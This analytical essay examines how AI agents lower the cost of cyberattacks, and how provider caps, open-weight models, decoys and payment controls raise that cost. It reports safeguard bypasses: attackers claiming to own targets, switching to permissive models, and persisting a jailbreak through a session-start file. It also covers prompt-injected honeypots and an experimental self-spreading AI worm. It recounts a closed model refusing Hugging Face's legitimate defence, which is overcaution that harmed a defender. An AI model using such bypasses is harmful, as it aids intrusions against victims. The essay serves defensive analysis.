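The limits described so far interrupt an agent that could have continued. Agents also stop because they misread an error, lose track of the plan or rely on a password they have invented. Someone who understands the attack then has to find out what went wrong. A script can't do that, and a second model of similar ability may get stuck in the same place. Capable attackers can automate the answers to forced pauses, so they are limited instead by this need for help. But the need doesn't come from any safeguard, and developers reduce it whenever they make agents more reliable.

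A rough way to estimate how often an agent needs help is

interventions ≈ task length / time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures that length by how long the task takes a human expert. The formula divides a long job into stretches of one time horizon each and assumes that a person checks the work after every stretch. For a job that would take an expert 160 hours, with 15 minutes of human attention per intervention, it gives:

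| Time horizon | Interventions | Human attention per job | Jobs one person can supervise in a 160-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 160 | 40 hours | 4 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 2.5 hours | 64 |
| 40 hours | 4 | 1 hour | 160 |
| 160 hours | 1 | 15 minutes | 640 |

The 15 minutes is an assumption, and it is probably too low for the longer horizons because the person has to read more unfamiliar work before finding the mistake.

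METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would need about four interventions to finish the 160-hour job. Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at around 12 hours early in the year, would have needed about 13. At the present rate, the horizon would reach 160 hours after two more doublings, or a little over seven months.

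METR's tasks include cybersecurity, but the work-week figure also covers other kinds of work, so it doesn't measure how long an attack an agent can complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, so the test can no longer measure improvement. The score also doesn't show how the model would do in a long intrusion. The AI Security Institute failed to get Fable 5 to complete a long attack, but this is only weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, because its safeguards interfered.

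### How far to trust the estimate

The horizons are uncertain because METR has few very long tasks. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. At those limits, the 160-hour job would need as many as 30 interventions or as few as two or three. METR has since added longer tasks.

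The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to a 40-hour horizon, that factor gives a range from 17 hours (nine interventions) to 92 hours (two interventions). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which agents reach any given horizon by about four months, which is little help to a defender who hopes to rely on agents' mistakes for several years.

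A steady doubling time can reflect uneven progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how a task's difficulty rises with the time a person needs to complete it, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula treats them alike, but an attacker's need for help may fall quickly over some ranges and slowly over others.

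The formula also depends on what happens after a failure. With a 50% horizon, half of the stretches fail, and a script could rerun those. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Automatic retries would have completed the mixed third, provided the script could recognize a success. The tasks it always failed would still have needed a person or a better model.

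Messy work should need more help than the formula predicts. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and its agents did worse on the messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records of research work inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% chance of success, the forecasts imply a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The 160-hour job would contain 800 stretches of 12 minutes, of which about 160 would fail, but only six stretches of 26.7 hours, of which about one would fail.

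AI models also fell short in other tests of open-ended work. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Criminals can accept lower standards. Breaking into a system is also closer to METR's tidy tasks than much office work is, because the agent can usually tell whether a login worked. Deciding which stolen files are worth money is messier and may require a person for longer.

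For crimes that depend on volume, the formula's biggest problem is the task length. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems don't depend on each other. By the same reasoning, breaking into 100 shops is 100 separate tasks. If each would take an expert eight hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon could finish most of them without help, and even an agent with an eight-hour horizon would finish about half. The attacker doesn't have to rescue the failures. The Hermes agent, for example, dropped Langflow and looked for another target without human help. Agents' mistakes therefore protect any one of a million small websites much less than they protect a particular ministry or bank, which an attacker can't swap for an easier victim.

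### What server limits buy, and what they cost

The best argument for caps and pauses on the provider's servers is that a user can't switch them off with a setting. They can also give the people under attack more time to respond. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours, possibly before anyone there had read the first alert. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report that agents in several campaigns used standard tools but left distinctive traces for defenders to find, and Otto described exploit_agent as similarly giving up stealth for speed. If a security team needs a day to react, slowing an attack from six hours to three days could prevent the theft, even if the delay takes none of the attacker's attention.

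Slowing attacks this much would also slow honest work. A cap of 100 commands a day would have stretched the 800-command intrusion over eight days. But Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, so the cap would stop many of them before the evening. It would also end overnight work like that at Nuro, an Anthropic customer whose research agents run through the night and return finished code for review in the morning. Among business customers who have adopted auto mode, those using it complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may come from keen users choosing the feature, but companies clearly want agents that need less attention, and Anthropic is removing permission prompts to meet that demand.

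Caps also need tightening as agents get faster. In OpenAI's simulations of computer work, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75, so a fixed limit on running time would let the newer model finish nearly twice as many tasks. A cap on parallel agents has the same weakness, but it keeps some of its value as long as agents can't open accounts themselves, because a more capable agent then doesn't give its owner more accounts. Signing in with a physical key for every run also doesn't get easier when the model improves, though an attacker can still hire people to do it. Approval prompts never limited hostile users. Pauses for questions will weaken as second models get better at answering in the user's place, and agents already need less help.

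A provider could reduce the harm to honest users by setting low caps for new, unverified accounts and raising them for customers who pass an identity check. A company like Nuro could then keep its agents running overnight, while someone with a batch of throwaway accounts would get only a few hours of agent work from each. If each throwaway account allowed eight agent hours in total and an attempt took 23, the attacker would need about three accounts per attempt and 35 per breach. At half an hour of work per account, each breach would take more than 17 hours of work, but buying the accounts at 26 cents apiece would add only about $9.

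## Open-weight models and resold access

An attacker who finds one provider's bans, caps and identity checks too much trouble can go elsewhere. Another company may offer a more permissive model, and a reseller may offer the same model without the checks. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it where no provider is watching. A safeguard on one model can therefore add no more effort for an attacker than the extra effort of using the next best option instead.

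### The most a safeguard can cost

In the cost model, a success costs (wh + c)/p on average, and each route to a model has its own values of h, c and p. If moving to a route takes F hours once and the attacker expects n successes there, the attacker will choose the route with the smallest value of

(wh + c)/p + wF/n

Suppose a strong hosted model performs as well as the agents in the Cairn campaign. Before the provider adds any safeguard, an attempt costs $4.17 and one in 12 succeeds, so a breach costs $50. A weaker model with no safeguards also runs unattended and costs the same per attempt, but only one attempt in 24 succeeds, so a breach costs $100. The safeguard on the strong model can then add at most $50 to the cost of a breach, because beyond that the attacker will switch to the weaker model. Spread over 12 attempts, $50 pays for about eight minutes of work per attempt at $30 an hour.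 A check that takes an hour per attempt costs this attacker no more than one that takes nine minutes, because either check makes the weaker model cheaper to use.

| Weaker model's success rate | Its cost per breach | Most the safeguard can add per breach | Human time per attempt at which the attacker switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | $50 | Nothing | Any |
| 1 in 24 | $100 | $50 | 8 minutes |
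| 1 in 60 | $250 | $200 | 33 minutes |
| 1 in 120 | $500 | $450 | 75 minutes |

The table leaves out the cost of switching to the weaker model, but an hour of setup at $30, spread over 100 breaches, adds only 30 cents to each. The price of the weaker model matters more. If it cost $1 per attempt and succeeded once in 24 attempts, a breach would cost $24, which is less than the strong model costs without any safeguard. An attacker who cares only about money would then already be using the weaker model, so the safeguard would make no difference.

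An hour-long check on every attempt would limit one person to about 13 breaches a month on the strong model. Switching to the weaker model also removes that limit, because it takes none of the attacker's time, but it raises the cost of each breach from $50 to $100. That still stops someone who earns $75 per breach. The attacker's time would still limit the number of breaches only if the weaker model needed a person's help. If each attempt took ten minutes of that person's time, the 24 attempts needed for a breach would take four hours, and one person could manage 40 breaches a month.

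### Attackers who changed models

Attack software makes it easy to switch between models. Artex has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google found a China-linked espionage group using the tool CC Switch to work with Claude, Gemini and Codex.

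Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted Artex, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. Ten had exposed their entire databases, so the researchers could see which models the operators used. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that these were mostly Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash models appearing most often. Three of the ten systems had American models set up. The researchers saw safeguards trigger only when an operator used Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

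This is direct evidence of switching, but it comes from one operator and doesn't explain why most of the others weren't using Claude in the first place. Price may be enough of a reason. Antipov (2026) reports in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* that one Artex campaign used 36 billion tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, for about $700 to $1,500, or two to four cents per million tokens. Another campaign spent $180 to $360 and found logins for an estimated 6,000 working game accounts, or three to six cents per account. At these prices, many operators might choose DeepSeek even if Claude never refused them. The FBI attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards, but it seems to be drawing on Check Point's research.

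Unit 42 found that the hacker who gave orders over Telegram used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so DeepSeek could have monitored or banned the hacker. But the hacker could then have rented computers and run a downloaded model, so open weights limit what pressure on any one hosting company can achieve. The same hacker reached Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, which made the requests harder to trace. The unattended attacks with DeepSeek failed because of settings on the targets, so a stronger model might have failed too.

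Many attackers don't need to switch models, because getting past the safeguards on the one they have takes far less of their attention. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined prompt logs that attackers had left behind. One attacker gave up on a censored model and turned to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Most got past the safeguards on the model they already had, often just by claiming to own the target or to be taking part in a security contest. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March–April 2026* describes an attacker who pasted a penetration-testing cheat sheet into a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and so never had to repeat the jailbreak.

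On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It linked their lower cost largely to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). (An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.) The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The rise is therefore more likely to come from cheaper labor than from new skills. Open models and resellers pose different problems for a provider because resold requests still run on the provider's own servers.

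### Other people's accounts

A reseller buys, creates or steals accounts and sells other people access to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools used in this trade. One China-linked group tried to use a public script that gets past CAPTCHAs and text-message checks to register premium accounts, then immediately cancels them. Another used a relay service that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that users can split the cost.

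When an attacker uses resold access, a ban takes up the reseller's time instead of the attacker's. If replacing an account by hand takes half an hour, a reseller who works 160 hours a month can replace 320 accounts. If each harmful unit has a 5% chance of detection, those accounts would last for about 6,400 units, shared among all the reseller's customers. Bans could therefore still limit the whole market, because the reseller's working hours are limited. A script that registers accounts automatically removes that limit, and such scripts are free to download.

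Pooling also weakens monitors that rely on a user's history, because it scatters an attacker's requests among harmless ones from strangers. But a relay sends many people's traffic through the same infrastructure. Google recommends that providers analyze network data associated with these services, which could let them ban a whole pool at once.

Stolen accounts are harder to deal with because their owners are real customers who may have passed every identity check. In October 2026 an attacker broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, affecting 1.4% of its users. Some lost as much as $1,700, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). That amount would pay for 34 breaches at the Cairn campaign's cost of $50 each.

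Criminals also collect access keys in bulk. An attack platform called Bissa Scanner targets credentials for AI providers at scale, according to daily.dev's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March–April 2026*, a summary of Check Point's research. In March 2026 a criminal group claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects companies' software to several AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many of those companies' AI keys. A later Google report, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, describes hackers stealing credentials and taking over victims' cloud environments. Someone who controls a company's cloud account may be able to run an open-weight model there at the company's expense.

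When somebody else pays the bill, c falls to zero and the attacker has little reason to choose a cheap model over the strongest one available. Stolen access therefore brings back attackers who had left closed models for cheaper ones. OpenAI requires approved network addresses and physical security keys for some vetted access. These requirements would make stolen accounts less useful, but they are easier to impose on a few vetted users than on every customer.

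### How far open models trail

How much effort a safeguard can impose on attackers depends on how much worse the unguarded alternative is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across all kinds of tasks, Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

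The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers of open models train more on material resembling the public benchmarks, which would make their models seem better at unfamiliar work than they are.

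An open model's lag in months can be roughly converted into the extra human attention an attacker would need. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that trails by six or seven months has a horizon between a quarter and a third as long. When the best closed model can finish a 40-hour task, the open one could finish a task of 10 to 13 hours. By the earlier formula, a job that takes an expert 160 hours would need 13 to 15 interventions instead of four. At 15 minutes each, that is three to four hours instead of one. So if a safeguard drove the attacker to the open model, the attacker would spend two or three more hours on each job. This assumes that the lag in test scores carries over to long tasks, which nobody has shown.

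Two extra hours could matter to someone breaking into a series of well-defended companies. They matter much less for small websites, because a break-in that would take an expert eight hours is within both models' horizons. Fraud needs even less capability. According to daily.dev, a phishing service called EvilTokens automates business email fraud with two Llama models and GPT-4o mini, and has jailbreaks built in. All three models are far behind today's best, so making the strongest models harder to misuse would do little to hinder such a service.

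### A worm that runs on its victims' computers

An attacker with a free model normally still has to pay for the computers that run it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that avoids this cost. The worm uses an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics chip, to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. When it takes over a computer with a suitable chip, it installs another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on simpler devices send their queries to those computers.

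The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had seeded with weaknesses common in real companies. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, using security advisories it read during the run.

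In the cost model, h and c are zero for each new victim, leaving only the one-off effort of building the worm. An ordinary worm also spreads without further effort or spending by the attacker, but it carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws can stop it. This worm uses its victims' computing power to tailor its attack to each target. No provider sees its requests to the model, so no provider can refuse them, ban the attacker or cap usage.

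Twenty machines in a week is slow compared with WannaCry, the 2017 worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have hidden the worm, so an alert company might have noticed it early. A criminal version would have to survive on networks without planted weaknesses, and its operators would still have to make money from the infections. Still, making attackers spend more time or money on hosted models would not protect anyone against a worm like this.

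### Should developers release the weights?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that cheap and powerful open models could lead to widespread and possibly devastating cyberattacks. Forlini reports that Amodei and others think governments may need to restrict how people distribute and use these models. Opponents of such restrictions reply that open models help defenders more than attackers, and point to what happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

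In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent was attacking it. The company asked a closed model for help defending itself, but the model refused because of its safeguards. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, which helped it fend off the attack. Cisco Talos notes that the attacking agents came from an evaluation with deliberately relaxed safeguards. OpenAI was running the evaluation, and the agents used a closed model.

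The episode shows how much a wrongly refused request can harm a defender, who may have only hours to respond. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more overall. Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if it had already arranged vetted access to a closed one, though many smaller organizations will not have done so when an attack begins. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face depends on people sharing open ones.

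Being able to switch models easily helped Hugging Face, just as it helps attackers. Restricting open models would make switching harder for everyone, and it would work only on unreleased models. Artex's developer removed its code on October 8, 2026, after criminals had misused it, but copies kept circulating, which suggests how hard it is to withdraw something after release. The leading open models also come mostly from Chinese companies, which an American law would not bind directly.

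The models already available are probably good enough for routine break-ins and fraud, so restrictions on new ones would come too late to help much. The case for restrictions is stronger where the next generation would add an ability attackers can't yet get for free, such as finding unknown flaws in hardened systems.

### What a hosted provider can still do

A provider's safeguards matter most for tasks that only its own model can do, and one new model can add many such tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced 181 Firefox exploits, while its predecessor produced two, according to daily.dev. Until an open model catches up, an attacker who wants that ability has to get past the safeguards, obtain someone else's access or do without. For tasks that an open model does equally well, a strict safeguard mostly inconveniences honest users. A provider that wants to limit attackers' time should compare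 its model with the best open ones every few months and relax the safeguards on tasks that those models do equally well.

At the present lag, keeping a new ability away from attackers delays them by about half a year. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws during that time, but the fixes help only if people install them. As Guan and colleagues point out, a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited had been available for months before the worm appeared. Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw is.

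A provider that drives attackers away also loses the ability to watch them. Anthropic and OpenAI learned about several of the campaigns described earlier from activity on their own services. An attacker who moves to a downloaded model leaves no such record, and investigators may have to wait for the attacker to make a mistake, such as leaving a control panel exposed.

Developers of open models could try to make safeguards that survive release. Ordinary refusal training does not survive it, as Panfilov and colleagues showed by removing it from 22 models. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attempts to retrain them, and the safeguards resisted retraining in many of their tests. Qi and colleagues then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that small changes to the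 retraining procedure could defeat such defenses.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

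That weakness would probably matter more in cybersecurity. The knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it, so a developer could not filter it out without making the model worse at programming. Guan and colleagues also found that a scaffold could make up for much of what a small model didn't know by supplying the relevant technical details during the task. Even if a model takes months to retrain, only one attacker has to succeed, because that person can publish the result for everyone else to download.

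## Defenses at the target and in the payment chain

An attacker who runs a downloaded model avoids every AI company's safeguards but still has to deal with the victim's systems and usually a bank. A break-in or a reply to a scam email does little harm until the attacker checks that the result is real, works out what is worth taking, gets somebody to pay, and turns the gain into money that nobody can recover. In the cost model, m is the number of hours this work takes after each success. The Artex operators automated nearly everything before this stage and still made no money.

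A defender can lengthen this stage without knowing which model the attacker used. Decoys can hide the real results among many false ones, so a person has to sort them, and banks can slow the transfer of stolen money.

### Sorting real finds from false ones

A honeypot is a decoy computer system meant only to attract attackers. Defenders also plant fake passwords and keys, called honeytokens. Honest users have no reason to use them, so any use raises an alarm.

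Decoys can also take up an attacker's time. Suppose an attacker's agents return with 10 real passwords and 1,000 fake ones, and a person needs two minutes to check each. Checking all 1,010 takes almost 34 hours, or 3 hours and 22 minutes per real password. In general, if each real find comes with k false ones and each check takes t, the checking time per real find is

t × (1 + k)

At $30 an hour, confirming each real password costs $101, twice what a fully automated breach cost in the Cairn example. One person could confirm about 47 a month. Herley's idea of flooding scammers with plausible replies works the same way, by making real victims rarer among the people who seem promising.

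The protection lasts only until a model can tell the fake passwords from the real ones. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave attacking agents a prompt describing the signs of known honeypots. The agents then correctly identified 97% of honeypots, up from 19%, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. If a model could sort passwords equally well, 30 of the 1,000 fakes would remain, and checking would take about eight minutes per real password. At the 19% rate, it would still take 2 hours and 44 minutes.

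An agent can also test a password by trying to log in, which takes none of the attacker's time. But if the password is a fake one planted as a honeytoken, the attempt reveals the intrusion, and the attacker may have to start again from a new address. If software can switch addresses too, the fake passwords take up hardly any of the attacker's attention.

### How AI agents respond to decoys

The decoys researchers built for AI attackers in 2024 relied on hidden instructions. Reworr (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put vulnerable servers online with text designed to make a language model reveal itself. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight seemed to come from AI agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes fake services whose replies contain instructions that a human operator can't see. These instructions mislead the attacking model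 or turn it against its owner's computer. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. The early decoys are therefore probably less effective now.

Other decoys use believable false content or exploit models' other weaknesses. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky's *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) exploited models' biases and limited memory, and trapped agents in loops. Its techniques protected all 11 test machines, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, but the attacking agents had no instructions for recognizing decoys. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90% of its commands on decoys.

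Newer systems respond to what the attacker does. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expands the decoy while the agent explores it. When the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist yet, a small model writes it, and the system records every invented fact so that later answers stay consistent. *AgentTrap* (2026) places fake pages beside the real vulnerable one and gives the agent a series of connected false responses.

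*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) describes a defense that instead diverts attackers to an isolated copy of the website. Before the site goes live, a model reads its source code and plans fake pages and passwords. Once a visitor uses one of these or attacks a predicted weak point, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether decoys prevent anything that an ordinary repair would not. The test site leaked a real key. Ghifiardi made one version with the leak removed and another with the key replaced by a fake that triggered an alarm.

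| Test | Attacker | Real break-ins or thefts without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perry* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 | 0 of 30, over three kinds of decoy |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models, 15 websites each | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| *AgentTrap* | Eight agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | Artex with a DeepSeek model | 35 of 60 | 0 of 51 valid runs |
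| Ghifiardi | A small open-weight model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, the same as after the repair alone |

These results measure prevention, but Wang and colleagues also counted how often an agent declared success. Of 724 such reports, 648 rested on evidence from the decoy, and no agent had broken into a real target. A person who spent two minutes on each report would have worked for 24 hours without finding a real break-in. Against an agent built to recognize decoys, the share of false reports was still 77.6%. When the same tests used ordinary decoys planted in advance, the agents broke into the same 29 targets as before. They ignored many of the planted items and dropped others after one or two checks, so planting 1,000 crude fake passwords around a network probably wouldn't produce the 34 hours of work in the example.

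Artex reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks where Roh and colleagues used decoys. In 20 of these it had not broken into anything, so its operator would have received only a false success. It also broke into the isolated copy in 61 of the 120 tasks. An operator might need much longer than two minutes to realize that such a break-in is worthless, because the copy behaves like the real site.

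Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different instructions, and the researchers collected their answers differently, but the result suggests that a strong model can already keep some false finds from reaching its operator. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with simply blocking the visitors it identified, which might have protected the sites just as well. Their test setup identified each attacker perfectly, but on the open internet, an attacker who changes address would look like a new visitor.

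Decoys are easier to justify as alarms. In Ghifiardi's test, removing the leak stopped every theft, and the fake key added no protection. But the key exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system cut off access. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports that 21 AI models marked traps for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. Models usually did so even when their reasoning had identified the trap. They also found more of the real weaknesses than people did, and the traps did not measurably distract them from those weaknesses. This was a written exercise with no penalty for marking an extra item, so the results may exaggerate how careless a real attacker's agents would be.

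An attacker who cannot afford to run a model against every target has a reason to choose targets carefully. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) had an agent rank machines by how genuine they looked and how severe their flaws were, then spend its budget on the most promising ones. Their test network had 12 real machines and eight decoys. Because the agent did the ranking, avoiding decoys took no human work per machine.

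Decoys can also catch honest users' software. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one instead and lost its access. Companies that let customers' agents into their systems can no longer assume that only an intruder would use a decoy key.

### Endless pages for crawlers

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, offers all its customers a well-known defense that wastes a machine's time. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes this defense, a maze of AI-generated pages for crawlers, which are programs that copy websites, often to train AI models. When a crawler ignores a site's request to stay away, Cloudflare adds hidden links that lead into the maze. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Human visitors can't see the links, so anything that follows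 them four pages deep is very likely a bot, and Cloudflare uses the bot's behavior to recognize it elsewhere.

Cloudflare chose a maze partly because blocking a crawler prompts its operator to try something else. An operator whose crawler is lost in the maze gets no alert and may not step in for some time. The maze wastes the operator's computing power but takes none of their attention, at least until someone has to clean the useless pages out of the collected data. A model could probably do much of that cleaning.

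Cloudflare gave no figures for how much the maze slows crawlers. The company still offered it in August 2026, according to its customer guide, *AI Labyrinth*. The maze targets companies that collect text, so it is weak evidence that a similar defense would slow hackers. An agent looking for a way into a shop's payment system has little reason to read the maze's pages about biology.

### Why thieves need money mules

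*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that getting money out of a bank account is much harder than stealing the password. US rules limit a customer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send their savings to a second account, claim fraud and have the bank repay them. Banks could not afford that, so they must be able to reverse transfers that require only a password.

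Thieves get around this with money mules. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief keeps the $8,100 and has in effect stolen it from the mule.

Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate from Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every mule. A journalist who interviewed more than 150 mules reported that most handled only one transfer, of slightly less than $10,000. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using them all would take 300,000 mules. Halving the number of stolen passwords would therefore not reduce theft as long as thieves still had more passwords than mules.

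Phishers' choice of targets supports this. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) reports that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 targeted PayPal, while the four largest US investment firms together attracted less than 1% of attacks. Those firms managed more than $4 trillion, and one of them, Fidelity, protected accounts with only a username and password. But Fidelity's customers seldom moved money out, whereas PayPal existed to send money to strangers.

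The argument has gaps. Much of the evidence that passwords are nearly worthless comes from asking prices on criminal markets, where nobody had documented a completed sale. The argument also covers only US consumer accounts around 2010. Businesses had less legal protection, and their banks didn't always recover stolen money. When thieves stole $217,000 from one company, its bank recovered $147,000.

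### Three banks behind most spam sales

Spammers who sell goods also need a bank. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the delivery of the product. They collected almost a billion web addresses over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

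Spammers could cheaply replace almost everything except the bank accounts that took their card payments. A new web address cost under a dollar, and thousands of companies could host a site. But a new account for card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks knowingly accepted spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that card issuers in Western countries refuse certain payments to the banks that spammers used. Investigators could identify each new bank with a few test purchases, faster than the spammers could open another account.

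This would limit attackers' attention if each new account took someone's time to open and served only a few sales. If the paperwork takes 20 hours and the account lasts for 10,000 sales, each sale requires about seven seconds of work. If issuers cut the account off after 100 sales, each sale requires 12 minutes, and the spammer earns nothing while waiting for the next account.

Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the study, and only one new bank appeared. This is consistent with a shortage of willing banks. But nobody had yet cut off the old ones, so it doesn't show how quickly spammers would find others if they had to. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not by itself end spam, because spammers had recovered from large setbacks before. The sales may also have been legal where the banks were located,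 which would make it harder to pressure the banks directly.

### Slowing a transfer down

Banks can put the same kind of pressure on a thief's working time by controlling individual payments. In 2010, US banks could hold deposits above $5,000 and deposits into accounts less than 30 days old. According to Florêncio and Herley, most also required a customer to appear in person or confirm by phone before making an irreversible transfer.

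Waiting out a delay takes the thief no work, but the delay gives the victim time to notice the theft. If half of the thief's transfers fail during a one-day wait, the thief has to prepare two for each one that goes through, which doubles the work per successful theft.

Limiting payments to new payees forces thieves to recruit more mules. If a customer can send only $1,000 to someone they have never paid before, a thief who wants $9,000 needs nine mules instead of one. Each mule takes about as much human effort to recruit as before, so the recruiting effort per stolen dollar rises about ninefold.

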